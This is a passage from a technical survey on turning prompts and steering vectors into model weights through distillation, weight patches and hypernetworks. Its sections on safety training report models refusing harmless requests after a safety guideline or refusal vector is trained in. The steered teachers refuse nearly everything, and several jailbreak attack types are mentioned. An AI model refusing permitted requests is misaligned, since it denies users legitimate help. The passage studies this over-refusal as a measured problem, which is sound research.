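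The student can be smaller than the teacher, and only the teacher needs to be able to use the prompt. Putting the 8-billion-parameter model's lessons into the prompts of smaller Qwen3 models could lower their accuracy, but training those models to match the prompted larger model raised it.

Prompted and distilled models also differed in Jin and colleagues' tests on six benchmarks of science, common sense, coding and tool use. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.9% without help and 69.0% with the best prompting method. The distilled student averaged 73.3% with no prompt, saving 500 to 1,500 tokens per query. It beat prompting on five benchmarks, most clearly on tool use (77.9% against 67.6%), but prompting did better on ScienceQA (86.2% against 85.0%).

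During training, the student's teacher had the correct answer to each question, while the prompted model had only other solved examples or general instructions, so the 4.3-point difference in the averages does not measure how well training captures a prompt. The gains did not extend to tasks less similar to the training tasks. The student scored 46.4% on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 47.6% for the original model, and solved 5 of 60 competition mathematics problems, compared with 6 for the original.

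Ye and colleagues suggest that their students beat the prompted model because the students trained on problems the prompted model never saw. This helps a developer who wants higher accuracy, but it complicates checking a conversion, because the student has learned something beyond the effect of the prompt.

### Whether the student absorbed the prompt's content

A control experiment by Hao and colleagues shows that a gain in accuracy may have little to do with the information in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on-policy on mathematics, with a teacher that was given the correct solution to each problem. Accuracy averaged over three competition tests rose by 10.6 points. They then repeated the training with a generic instruction that contained no mathematics in place of the solutions.

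| What the teacher saw | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct reference solutions | 10.6 |
| "Brief": reduce unnecessary reasoning and answer quickly | 17.5 |
| "Decisive": commit to one approach and do not backtrack | 16.9 |
| "Critical": question every step and consider alternatives | 1.7 |

Training also produced substantial gains when the teacher saw wrong solutions or solutions to other problems. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, likewise found that training was still effective when the teacher saw a worked solution to a different problem. A student can therefore improve at mathematics without learning the solutions its teacher saw.

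Hao and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from lower entropy. "Brief" and "Decisive" made the teacher's next-token distributions much more concentrated, and a student that learns this concentration switches between alternatives less often. But the correct solutions reduced the teacher's entropy very little and still produced a gain of 10.6 points, while "Critical" reduced it little or not at all and produced a gain of 1.7. Lower entropy therefore can't explain all of the gains, and part of the benefit of correct solutions may well come from their content.

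These results make it unclear how much of the improvement from medical and safety prompts comes from the medical advice or the safety rules. Measuring that requires one extra training run as a control, with a student trained on a generic prompt using the same queries and number of steps.

A more direct check is to measure what the prompt asks for. The student trained with "Brief" may have absorbed the instruction, but the length of its answers would show this better than its mathematics score. If a prompt contains facts, the engineer can ask the student questions that require knowing them, as with the invented coach. Even if the student passes these tests, it may have picked up unintended traits from the teacher.

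### Safety prompts and refusals of harmless requests

Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning, a loss known as the "safety tax". Fu and colleagues tried to reduce it with on-policy distillation in five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A frozen teacher received a prompt encouraging refusal when the query was harmful and one encouraging helpfulness when it was benign. The student received neither prompt, so it had to learn to distinguish harmful queries from benign ones.

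On harmful queries, the teacher and the original model differed most in the first ten tokens of the response, where a model starts to comply or refuse. The differences were especially large for words such as "Sure" and "Here". Distillation automatically concentrates on these tokens because positions where the two models already agree contribute little to the loss, whereas ordinary fine-tuning weights all response tokens equally.

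The comparison method, ThinkSafe, fine-tunes a model on safe answers that it wrote earlier under a refusal prompt. On average, the on-policy students scored 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. On-policy training may not account for all of these gains, because the methods also differ in other ways. Only the on-policy method uses a helpfulness prompt for benign queries, and it matches whole distributions rather than sampled answers.

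On three tests of harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B's average rate of harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 3.9% after on-policy training, compared with 13.8% after ThinkSafe. Its reasoning score stayed about the same (71.4 before training and 72.0 after), while ThinkSafe reduced it to 67.8. But its refusals of the benign prompts in WildBenign rose from 0% to 20.8%, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe. The other four on-policy students refused between 7.6% and 11.3% of these prompts, fewer than their ThinkSafe counterparts did. None of the original models had refused more than 0.5%.

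Resistance to attacks improved unevenly. Attacks that force the model to begin its answer with harmful text never succeeded against the trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. But three of the five on-policy students did worse than the ThinkSafe models against attacks that keep revising the prompt in response to the model's answers.

The model can write the guideline itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, gave a model a few harmful and benign requests and had it write a guideline for separating them. The model revised the guideline four times based on its own mistakes, and the researchers kept the version that scored best in the model's self-evaluation. They then fine-tuned the model on 400 responses it had written with the guideline in the prompt, keeping only responses that correctly answered or refused.

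The results below come from WildJailbreak, whose benign prompts resemble attempts to trick a model into complying with a harmful request.

| Model | Measure | Original | Guideline in the prompt | Guideline trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 48.6% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Benign prompts not refused | 96.7% | 96.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 52.4% | 92.4% | 94.3% |
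| Qwen3-14B | Benign prompts not refused | 96.2% | 96.2% | 80.9% |

Putting the guideline in the prompt made both models much safer with almost no extra refusals. Training it into the weights kept most or all of the safety gain but made the models refuse about a sixth or a fifth of benign prompts, so the over-refusal came from the conversion. One likely reason is that a prompted model has the guideline's exceptions in its prompt each time, while the trained model has to infer them from a few hundred examples. With more training examples, the 8-billion-parameter model became steadily safer, but its refusals of benign prompts rose sharply beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind.

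In one case, the trained model reasoned that it should write a harmless story because the request described consenting characters, but then refused. Further training on pairs of right and wrong decisions corrected that answer, but lowered the overall refusal rate on benign prompts by only one percentage point in each model.

A test set of more ordinary harmless requests would have missed most of this increase in refusals. On XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 2.8% of prompts before training and 4.4% afterwards. Anyone converting a safety prompt should therefore compare the prompted and trained models on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

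### Putting the prompt back

A deployer may keep using the old system prompt with the distilled model, by mistake or as a precaution, but this often lowers accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts on-policy in 14 combinations of model and task, on tasks that included medical questions, harmful-content classification, games and mathematics. In 8 of the combinations, restoring the prompt reduced accuracy, and many answers that had been correct without it became wrong.

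This can happen because the on-policy objective compares the teacher with the student only when the student does not see the prompt, so training does not constrain what the student does when the prompt is restored. The prompt may then push the model further in the direction that training already moved it. In some combinations, restoring the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it.

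Training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt did not work reliably. When the teacher has several good ways of answering, the student can learn one with the prompt and another without it. Wang, Chen and colleagues added a forward KL term that keeps the student's output with the prompt close to its own output without it. This adds one forward pass per training step. The term reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was added. That share fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average.

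## Computing a weight update from a prompt without training on it

Some researchers avoid a separate distillation run for every prompt by computing the weight change directly from the model's activations. Others train a second network once, which then outputs a weight change for any input text.

### An exact update for one token

A prompt influences a later token only through attention. Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP block for some token when the prompt is missing, and a + δ the vector that reaches it when the prompt is there. The block first multiplies this vector by a matrix W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a change to W can make up for the missing prompt exactly:

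Δ = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

The proof takes one line, since aᵀa = ‖a‖²:

(W + Δ)a = Wa + Wδ(aᵀa)/‖a‖² = W(a + δ)

The update has rank one and exists whenever a is not zero. Of all the matrices that give the same result when multiplied by a, it has the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

This weight change corrects only the computation inside the MLP block. The residual stream also carries the vector a past the block, so the sum that leaves the layer still lacks δ. Dherin and colleagues therefore add δ to the block's output bias, which amounts to a steering vector for this one token. The next layer then receives the same vector as it would with the prompt, and its weight and bias changes can be computed in the same way. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched and prompted models agreed to about one part in a million.

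A two-dimensional example shows why the update depends on the token. Let W be the identity, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then Δ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and (W + Δ)a = (1, 1), as required. Suppose a second token has the vector (0, 1), and the prompt would add (1, 0) to it. The patched matrix returns (0, 1), as W did, so the prompt's effect is missing for this token. In general, Δ has no effect on any vector perpendicular to a.

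Adding the single matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) to W gives (1, 1) for both tokens. But the same matrix then has to add (1, 1) to the output for a third token, (1, 1), regardless of what the prompt would add. In a model whose vectors have d entries, a single matrix can be chosen to give the right result for at most d linearly independent vectors, and it will be right for any others only by chance.

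In linear attention, a simplified form that skips the softmax normalisation, the prompt's contribution is δ = Kq, where q is the token's query vector and K is a fixed matrix computed from the prompt alone. Softmax attention makes each token's attention weights sum to one, so δ is no longer a fixed matrix times q.

The formula also needs an output bias, which Gemma and Llama models lack. An extension in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) still requires one. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by applying rank-one updates to the MLP block's two input matrices and putting the missing δ into the scale of the normalisation that follows the block. This involves dividing by each entry of the block's normalised output, which is impossible where an entry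 is zero and unstable in low-precision arithmetic.

On Gemma 3 models, their patched weights almost exactly reproduced the next-token scores of a model prompted to write a weather forecast for Mars. But the researchers computed new weights for every token, and each computation required running the original model with the full prompt to find δ, so an exact patch of this kind saves no computation.

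The theorem also doesn't show that a model learns from its prompt the way it learns from training. Dherin and colleagues show that, as the prompt grows token by token, the patches can be written as steps of gradient descent, but they note that this is true of any sequence of additive updates. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Their better evidence that the patches resemble training comes from the regression models, where the patches pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples.

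### One fixed patch for every token

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one vector and one matrix that come as close as possible to the exact patches over a set of example tokens. For the vector, the least-squares answer is the average:

v = (1/n) Σ δᵢ

The average of the δᵢ is a difference in means, taken on the same tokens with and without the prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues conclude that the result justifies the usual way of making steering vectors, but it shows only that the average is the best single vector for approximating the δᵢ by squared error. Even the best single vector may still approximate them poorly, and steering vectors often come from two sets of different texts.

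For the matrix D, they minimise Σ ‖Daᵢ − Wδᵢ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives D Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ = Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ, and so

D = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors aᵢ span the whole space. With fewer tokens than dimensions, many matrices fit the examples equally well, and one way to choose among them is to penalize the size of D.

To compute a patch, the algorithm runs the original model on the instruction, an input and the answer, and runs the patched model on the same text without the instruction. Starting at the lowest layer, it measures the difference between the two models after attention, solves for v and D, and applies them before moving up, so that later layers can correct the errors of earlier ones. Gemma has no output bias to hold v, so a further least-squares fit incorporates v into the MLP block's output matrix. The method uses no gradient descent, but it needs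 examples with answers. For arithmetic, it took ten rounds, each adding a tenth of the computed patch.

The results below are for Gemma 3 1B, in percent. The patches came from ten examples each, or five for the capitals.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Fixed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits: accuracy | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrite toxic sentences: still toxic | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Rewrite toxic sentences: similarity to a reference | 68.1 | 62.2 |
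| Translate a French word: similarity to the right answer | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate a Spanish word: similarity to the right answer | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital: accuracy | 79.0 | 47.6 |

A classifier had marked 90.5% of the original toxic sentences as toxic, so the patch worked about as well as the instruction, though with some loss of meaning. The patch was comparable to prompting on translation but not on capitals, where accuracy fell by 31 points, although Mazzawi and colleagues call both results highly comparable. The test countries were not among the examples, so the patch had to make the model use knowledge it already had, and it failed in about four in ten cases where the prompt succeeded. All these tests use inputs the instruction was meant for, so they don't measure how a patch affects other inputs. A model patched to multiply, for example, might also multiply when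 someone lists three numbers for another reason.

The approximation does worse when the prompt contains new information. Mazzawi and colleagues put made-up dictionaries of keys and values into the prompt and computed patches from questions such as "the value of M["key"] is". They asked the patched model either questions of the same form or rewordings such as "what is stored in M under the key". The prompted model answered every question of the original form correctly.

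| Dictionary entries | Same wording (%) | New wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 91 | 42.7 |

They attribute the drop to overfitting. The algebra suggests that this happens because the examples determine D only along the directions spanned by their token vectors, and new wording produces vectors that lie partly outside that span. More varied examples should help. In the regression experiments of Dherin and colleagues, a fixed patch for a one-layer transformer transferred better to new queries as the number of example queries rose from 1 to 100.

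### Networks that turn a text into a LoRA

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) trains one to read a document and produce a LoRA for a frozen language model, which can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The training objective is the same as in context distillation, but the gradient updates a single hypernetwork across about 3.2 million texts instead of a separate student for each text.

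The frozen model processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes the model's activations at every layer as input. For each layer, an attention module with eight learned queries condenses the activations into eight vectors, however long the document is. An output layer turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B, so the product BA has rank 8. The method splits a long document into chunks and concatenates their LoRAs along the rank dimension, so each chunk adds 8 to the rank.

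On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, Gemma 2 2B with a generated LoRA reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in the prompt. Generating the LoRA took less than a second. On a sample of 100 questions, generated LoRAs reached 86.6%, compared with 65.0% for LoRAs distilled on 100 generated queries per passage, each of which took more than ten minutes to produce. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation with hundreds or thousands of queries to outperform their method, so its advantage is speed.

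Results on long documents were mixed. After training on texts of at most 256 tokens, a simplified version of the hypernetwork could retrieve a four-digit number hidden in 40,000 tokens, five times the length the base model can process. On realistic questions about long documents, the full version reached 86% of the score obtained with the document in the prompt on one benchmark, but only about half on two others. With Mistral 7B as the base model, neither the hypernetwork nor distillation did much better than using no document.

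Doc-to-LoRA generates the update for each layer separately. CLIK, the generator from *Encode Once, Answer Many*, produces the whole LoRA jointly, using attention between the pieces within a layer and across layers. Removing both kinds of attention cut CLIK's average score from 30.0 to 11.4. The paper also retrained Doc-to-LoRA and *SHINE* (2026), another generator of this type, on the same data for Qwen3-4B. The scores below are averages over six question-answering benchmarks. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. The times and sizes are for documents of 2,048 tokens.

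| Method | Average F1 | Time to process a document (ms) | Stored per document (MiB) | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 16.8 | – | – | – |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 13.6 | 282 | 40.5 | 13,000 |
| SHINE, retrained | 21.2 | 259 | 40.5 | 13,600 |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 427 | 40.5 | 39,100 |
| CLIK-B | 26.4 | 204 | 2.8 | 10,300 |
| Document in the prompt, cached | 50.4 | 182 | 288 | – |

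Caching means the model reads the document once and keeps the resulting attention keys and values for later questions. It is the fairest comparison for the generators, and it gives far better answers than any of them. It is also nearly as fast. After the first reading, a new question takes 3.7 milliseconds to produce its first token with caching and 3.5 with CLIK. A LoRA uses less memory, however. With 32 documents in use at once, CLIK produced 8,300 tokens per second and caching produced 5,200.

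For each document, CLIK-B generates only one of the six matrices in each layer's LoRA, the output factor for the MLP's output matrix. It shares the other five across all documents. CLIK-B still keeps most of CLIK's score, which means that much of a generated LoRA has little to do with the particular document. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, likewise found that Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE generate similar LoRAs for different documents, while LoRAs fine-tuned directly on different documents are nearly orthogonal.

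To test how much of a document's content the LoRAs convey, the researchers replaced one fact in a passage with an invented value that the model could not have learned in training. The model answered correctly 72.5% of the time with CLIK's LoRAs, 43.2% with Doc-to-LoRA's, and 93.8% with the passage in the prompt. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, the model followed the passage in 56.1% of cases with CLIK's LoRA and 84.7% with the passage in the prompt.

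Training the hypernetwork takes the most compute. The original Doc-to-LoRA took five days on eight H200 GPUs (960 GPU-hours) for a 2-billion-parameter model, and each new base model needs its own hypernetwork. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this compute by training most of the hypernetwork on small models, then giving it new input and output layers for use with a large one. With the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek v4 Flash, the resulting LoRAs raised next-token accuracy on unseen documents from 63.4% to 84.9%. This test is easier than answering questions because the model saw the correct preceding tokens at every step.

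### Storing facts and storing behaviour

A stored fact should affect only the answers that need it, whereas a behaviour such as brevity should affect almost every answer. Fixed weight patches did well on behaviours that push most inputs in the same direction, but poorly on dictionaries, where each key needs its own response. Generators that turn documents into weight updates are trained on questions about the text, and the updates they produce can store facts while also disrupting the model's behaviour.

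The low score of the retrained Doc-to-LoRA is an example. On SQuAD, its answers had a recall of 79.1% but a precision of 20.2%, compared with a precision of 67.4% when the passage was in the prompt. The LoRA supplied the right fact, but the model gave it in a long reply even though the prompt told it to output only the answer. The low precision also helps explain why the score is worse than the results of Charakorn and colleagues, who reported only recall for Qwen3-4B because its answers were so wordy.

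Charakorn and colleagues also gave their hypernetwork a system prompt, "You are a useful assistant.", and then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. The model scored 0.201 with the sentence in its prompt, 0.211 after ordinary distillation of the sentence, and 0.096 with the hypernetwork's LoRA. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every later question as one about the stored text, because all its training questions were. *Encode Once, Answer Many* reports less harm from LoRAs made from ordinary passages. With either CLIK or Doc-to-LoRA, the model kept about 96% of its accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions.

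A hypernetwork trained on instructions may do better. *LatentSkill* (2026) converts skill files, which tell an AI agent how to carry out a task, into LoRAs. Scaling a LoRA strengthens or weakens its effect. Devine and colleagues report that these LoRAs outperformed putting the same files in the prompt.

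## Training the weights to imitate a steered model

Distillation can also use a steered model as the teacher instead of a prompted one. Developers usually do this when no fixed matrix and bias can reproduce the steering edit, such as when the size of the added vector grows with the activation's norm. It is also useful when a developer wants only some of a vector's effects. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector that makes a model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Adding that vector as a bias would reproduce the steered model exactly, so the new model would also refuse almost everything.

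Earlier work trained on activations directly. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced Low-Rank Representation Adaptation, which trains a LoRA to shift the model's internal representations along a contrast vector. The more recent methods compare next-token probabilities instead, so the student can produce the same behaviour with different internal activations.

### The procedure

The engineer finds a direction, usually a difference in means, and chooses a layer and a strength. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with the scaled vector added at that layer. The student starts as another copy, without the vector. Training uses the same losses as context distillation, but the steered teacher's distribution, Tᵥ, replaces the prompted teacher's. After training, the engineer runs the student without the teacher or the vector.

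Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested this on single-token answers. They asked models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models answered "No" too often, so the team steered four of them toward "Yes". They chose the steering strength that most lowered the threshold for acting while barely changing the ability to tell good actions from bad ones. They then trained each student to match its steered copy on 940 questions.

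On new questions, the threshold moved toward acting in all four students, though the change in one was not quite significant. Accuracy rose by one to five points, and the ability to tell good actions from bad did not change significantly. A random vector of the same length moved the threshold at most a fifth as far. The shift also appeared on six other benchmarks, two of which have no yes-or-no answer. On those two, however, a Qwen3-8B student showed half to three quarters of the shift when its teacher had no steering vector and only a higher score for the word "Yes".

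An engineer can also fine-tune the student on text that the steered model wrote. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) presents evidence that such a student acquires the steering vector itself. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measures what the steering adds by comparing students trained on reasoning that a steering vector has shortened with students trained on matched reasoning written without steering.

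### Learning refusal from a teacher that refuses everything

Li and colleagues computed their refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and added it at one layer for every token. The four steered teachers then refused 96.5% to 100% of 805 harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. When asked who Larry Page is, one responded that it could not help with hacking or fraud, and another's response described cleaning a showerhead as unsafe.

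Li and colleagues want the student to refuse only harmful requests, and their choice of training prompts is meant to help. They train on just 100 prompts, all harmful, so the loss never compares the student with the teacher on a harmless request. But the student also gets no examples of harmless requests that it should answer. The method therefore depends on the original model already treating the two kinds of request differently, and probably also on the short training, which is a single pass through the prompts in batches of four.

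The loss also covers only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. To choose them, Li and colleagues have the teacher write eight responses to each of the 160 harmless instructions. At each of the first five or seven positions, they compute

Δ(v) = log( Tᵥ(v) / B(v) )

for every token v, where B is the original model's distribution. The 200 tokens with the highest Δ at a position receive one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall form the set K. When the researchers looked only at the first position, the top tokens were openings such as "I" and "Sorry". With seven positions, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" came to the top.

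It matters that the teacher writes these responses. When the original Llama-3-8B wrote them instead, line breaks and other formatting tokens dominated the set. Training on that set raised the model's rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

The training loss at each position is reverse KL with the sum restricted to K:

Σ_{v∈K} S(v) log( S(v) / Tᵥ(v) )

Other tokens do not enter the sum, so the student can keep its own relative probabilities for the words and symbols used in mathematics or code. The restriction also changes where the loss is lowest. Over the whole vocabulary, reverse KL is lowest when S equals Tᵥ, but each term S log(S/Tᵥ) is lowest when S = Tᵥ/e, about 37% of the teacher's probability. All 50 tokens can take this value at once, because the rest of the probability can go to tokens outside K. If the teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.9 at the start of a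 refusal, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.33. Even unlimited training on this loss would therefore favour a student that refuses less consistently than its teacher.

Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities so that they sum to one. This reduced harmful answers further in three of the four models but damaged other skills. Llama-3.2-3B's score on the mathematics test GSM8K was 48.7 with rescaling and 72.0 without it.

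### How much of the teacher's safety the student keeps

The table shows attack success (the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer), averaged over seven safety benchmarks. It also shows the percentage of harmless AlpacaEval instructions that each model refuses. The prompted model has a system prompt that tells it never to produce harmful content.

| Model | Attack success: original | Prompted | Steered teacher | Student | Harmless refused: original | Steered teacher | Student |
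|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 2.2 | 98.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 4.46 | 0.00 | 1.48 | 1.4 | 96.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 2.44 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 2.1 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 3.54 | 1.6 | 100 | 1.2 |

The Qwen students achieved about 70% of their teachers' reduction in attack success, compared with 23% for Llama-3.2-3B and 6% for Llama-3-8B. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained the Llama models at a tenth of the learning rate used for Qwen. Most of the benchmarks also left little room for improvement. More than half of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from SORRY-Bench, where attack success fell from 19.3% to 7.3%.

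The students did not pick up the teachers' habit of refusing everything, although refusals of harmless instructions nearly doubled in both Qwen models. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a safety guideline into Qwen3, most of the false refusals it caused were on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. AlpacaEval would miss a similar problem here because it consists of ordinary requests.

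Li and colleagues measured general ability with five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding. When the models always generated the most probable token, each student's average stayed within a point of the original model's. With random sampling at temperature 1, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its MATH score fell from 35.4 to 23.8.

Li and colleagues conclude from the steered models' low attack success that steering makes a better safety teacher than a system prompt. But the table compares only the teachers, and the steered ones score near zero because they refuse nearly everything. A fair test would train a second student from the prompted teacher. In three of the four models, attack success was also lower with the system prompt alone than in the trained student. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it was 0.69% with the prompt and 3.54% after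 training. A developer who controls the system prompt may therefore not need this training, provided the prompt doesn't cause many false refusals.

Li and colleagues also trained students on the full vocabulary instead of the restricted tokens. This lowered the average of the MATH and HumanEval (coding) scores in every model, by 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 3.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Using forward KL also lowered the scores. These comparisons support the claim that restricting the tokens protects other skills, but they cover only mathematics and coding, so they don't show whether the restriction also prevents false refusals.

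### Steering toward the model's own successful attempts

Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, use a steered teacher to improve reasoning. A model solves 512 mathematics problems four times each. Attempts that reach the correct answer within a set number of tokens (4,096 or 8,192, depending on the model) form one group. Wrong, unfinished and overlong attempts form the other. The direction d is the difference in means between the groups, with every token's activation scaled to length 1 beforehand and the result scaled to length 1 as well. The teacher's activation is then

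h′ = h + α‖h‖d

They chose the steering layer and strength by cutting off attempts from the second group partway through and letting the model finish them with and without steering. At the best setting for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, steering raised the share of correct answers from 26.6% to 66.0%. A student trained with this setting scored 71.9% on competition mathematics, and students trained with five other settings scored between 68.7% and 69.9%.

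The student trains on its own responses for 200 updates, using forward KL with a cap on each vocabulary item's contribution. The table gives average percent accuracy on four mathematics competitions. One comparison method uses the same loss, but its teacher sees a reference solution. The other is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones.

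| Model | Original | Original, steered | Student of teacher with solution | GRPO | Student of steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 25.6 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 13.8 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 62.2 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

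The student trained on the steered teacher did best on all five models, but some of its leads are small. Lu and colleagues recomputed the direction from 256 and from 128 problems. Both new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the original, yet the students scored 70.4% and 72.1%, so a lead of a point or less could be chance. The gain over the original model is better established, since even a direction computed from 16 problems produced a student that scored 70.8%. Random, shuffled and reversed directions all made the student worse as training went on.

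When steered, two of the five models do very badly at writing whole solutions. As a teacher, the steered model only predicts the next token of text written by an unsteered student, so its errors can't accumulate over thousands of tokens. The student is therefore not a copy of the steered model in any sense that matters for a faithful conversion. An engineer who tested only the steered model's full solutions would also have rejected the vector that produced the best student.

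The vector seems to carry information about finishing efficiently as well as being correct. A direction computed by contrasting short correct attempts with long correct ones improved the student throughout training. A direction computed by contrasting correct and incorrect attempts of similar length helped at first but later lowered accuracy below the original model's.

### Why steering keeps its signal late in a response

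If the teacher is given a reference solution, that solution appears in its context once, before the student's response. As the response gets longer, the context contains more of the student's text, and the solution probably affects the teacher's predictions less. A steered teacher, by contrast, adds the steering vector at every position.

Lu and colleagues computed how strongly each teacher would change the student's token scores on 256 fixed responses. In the first 2,000 tokens, the teacher with the solution had 97% of the steered teacher's effect. This fell to 85% in the next 2,000 tokens and 66% after the first 16,000.

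A stronger push helps only if it goes in the right direction. The late part of this difference also can't explain the accuracies in the table, because both methods trained with a window of 4,096 tokens, which excludes the positions where the gap is widest. In a separate experiment, students of the steered teacher beat the original model with every window from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Students of the teacher with the solution did worse than the original model, sometimes only slightly, with every window from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

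Steering can also correct a teacher that sees the solution. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that students of such teachers learned to cite a solution they had never seen, with phrases such as "the example solution". In Qwen3-4B, training raised the share of responses with such a citation from 13.6% to 66.7% and lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 59.4% to 52.5%. The researchers then subtracted a "citing the reference" direction from the teacher's activations and added one for reconsidering earlier steps. The new student cited a reference in 13.1% of responses and scored 61.1%. Prompting the teacher to make the same changes produced a worse student than leaving the teacher alone. On the other two models, the steered teacher's student came within a point of the original model's accuracy, so the vectors mostly repaired damage caused by the training.

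### Steering inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes shows it. GRPO compares each sampled answer with the average of its group, so it can't reinforce a behaviour that appears in none of the group's answers. *VSPO* (Vector-Steered Policy Optimization; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to make rare behaviours appear among the sampled answers.

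For each question, the model writes several answers, each with a different steering strength β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward is

r = (task reward) + wβ

where w sets the importance of the behaviour. Suppose w = 1, a correct answer earns 1, and the answers at strengths 0 and 0.3 are wrong. The rewards are then 0.7, 0.85, 0, 1.15 and 0.3, with an average of 0.6. Training makes the three correct answers more likely, especially the one steered at 0.15. It makes the answer steered at 0.3 less likely, even though that one received the strongest push toward the behaviour. The update uses the probabilities of the model without the vector, so the behaviour moves into the weights.

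Here the student learns from whichever steered answers score well, without a teacher distribution to match, and it can end up far from any one steered version of the original model. Zhang and colleagues call the sampled answers on-policy because the current model writes them, but the update does not correct for the vector's effect on which answers are sampled. Strong steering would make this mismatch worse, which is a reason to keep the strengths small.

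In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to explain its answers at an expert's level. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, a language model's rating of the explanations rose from 26.3 to 64.3. Adding the rating to the reward in ordinary GRPO raised the rating only to 30.6, and fine-tuning on explanations by a stronger model raised it to 45.0. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%, but most of that gain doesn't depend on steering, since fine-tuning followed by ordinary GRPO reached 71.6%.

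Steering also helped when prompts contained a misleading statement supporting a wrong answer. The original model was right only 23.6% of the time, so many groups of answers contained no correct one to reinforce. Training with a vector for independent reasoning raised accuracy to 64.2%, the highest of the methods tested. The other experiments trained models to sound more or less confident and to reason more briefly. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained with steering for brevity answered 60.8% of questions correctly using 2,345 tokens on average, compared with 59.1% and 2,617 tokens for a model trained with a length penalty.

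The method depends on a good vector, and Zhang and colleagues name this dependence as its main limitation. They built most of their vectors from 200 pairs of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten in opposite styles. The behavioural part of the reward depends on the steering strength, and the formula does not include a measure of whether the answer shows the behaviour. If the vector also changes something else, such as tone, training will reinforce that change too.

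## When a steering vector can stand in for a weight change

An engineer can write a constant steering vector into a model's weights exactly by adding it to a bias term, if the model has a suitable one. Replacing a weight change with a steering vector is harder, because a weight change usually shifts the activations at each token by a different amount. A constant vector can replace it only if this variation matters little for the behaviour, or if the rest of the network can produce that variation.

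### LoRA as steering with a variable strength

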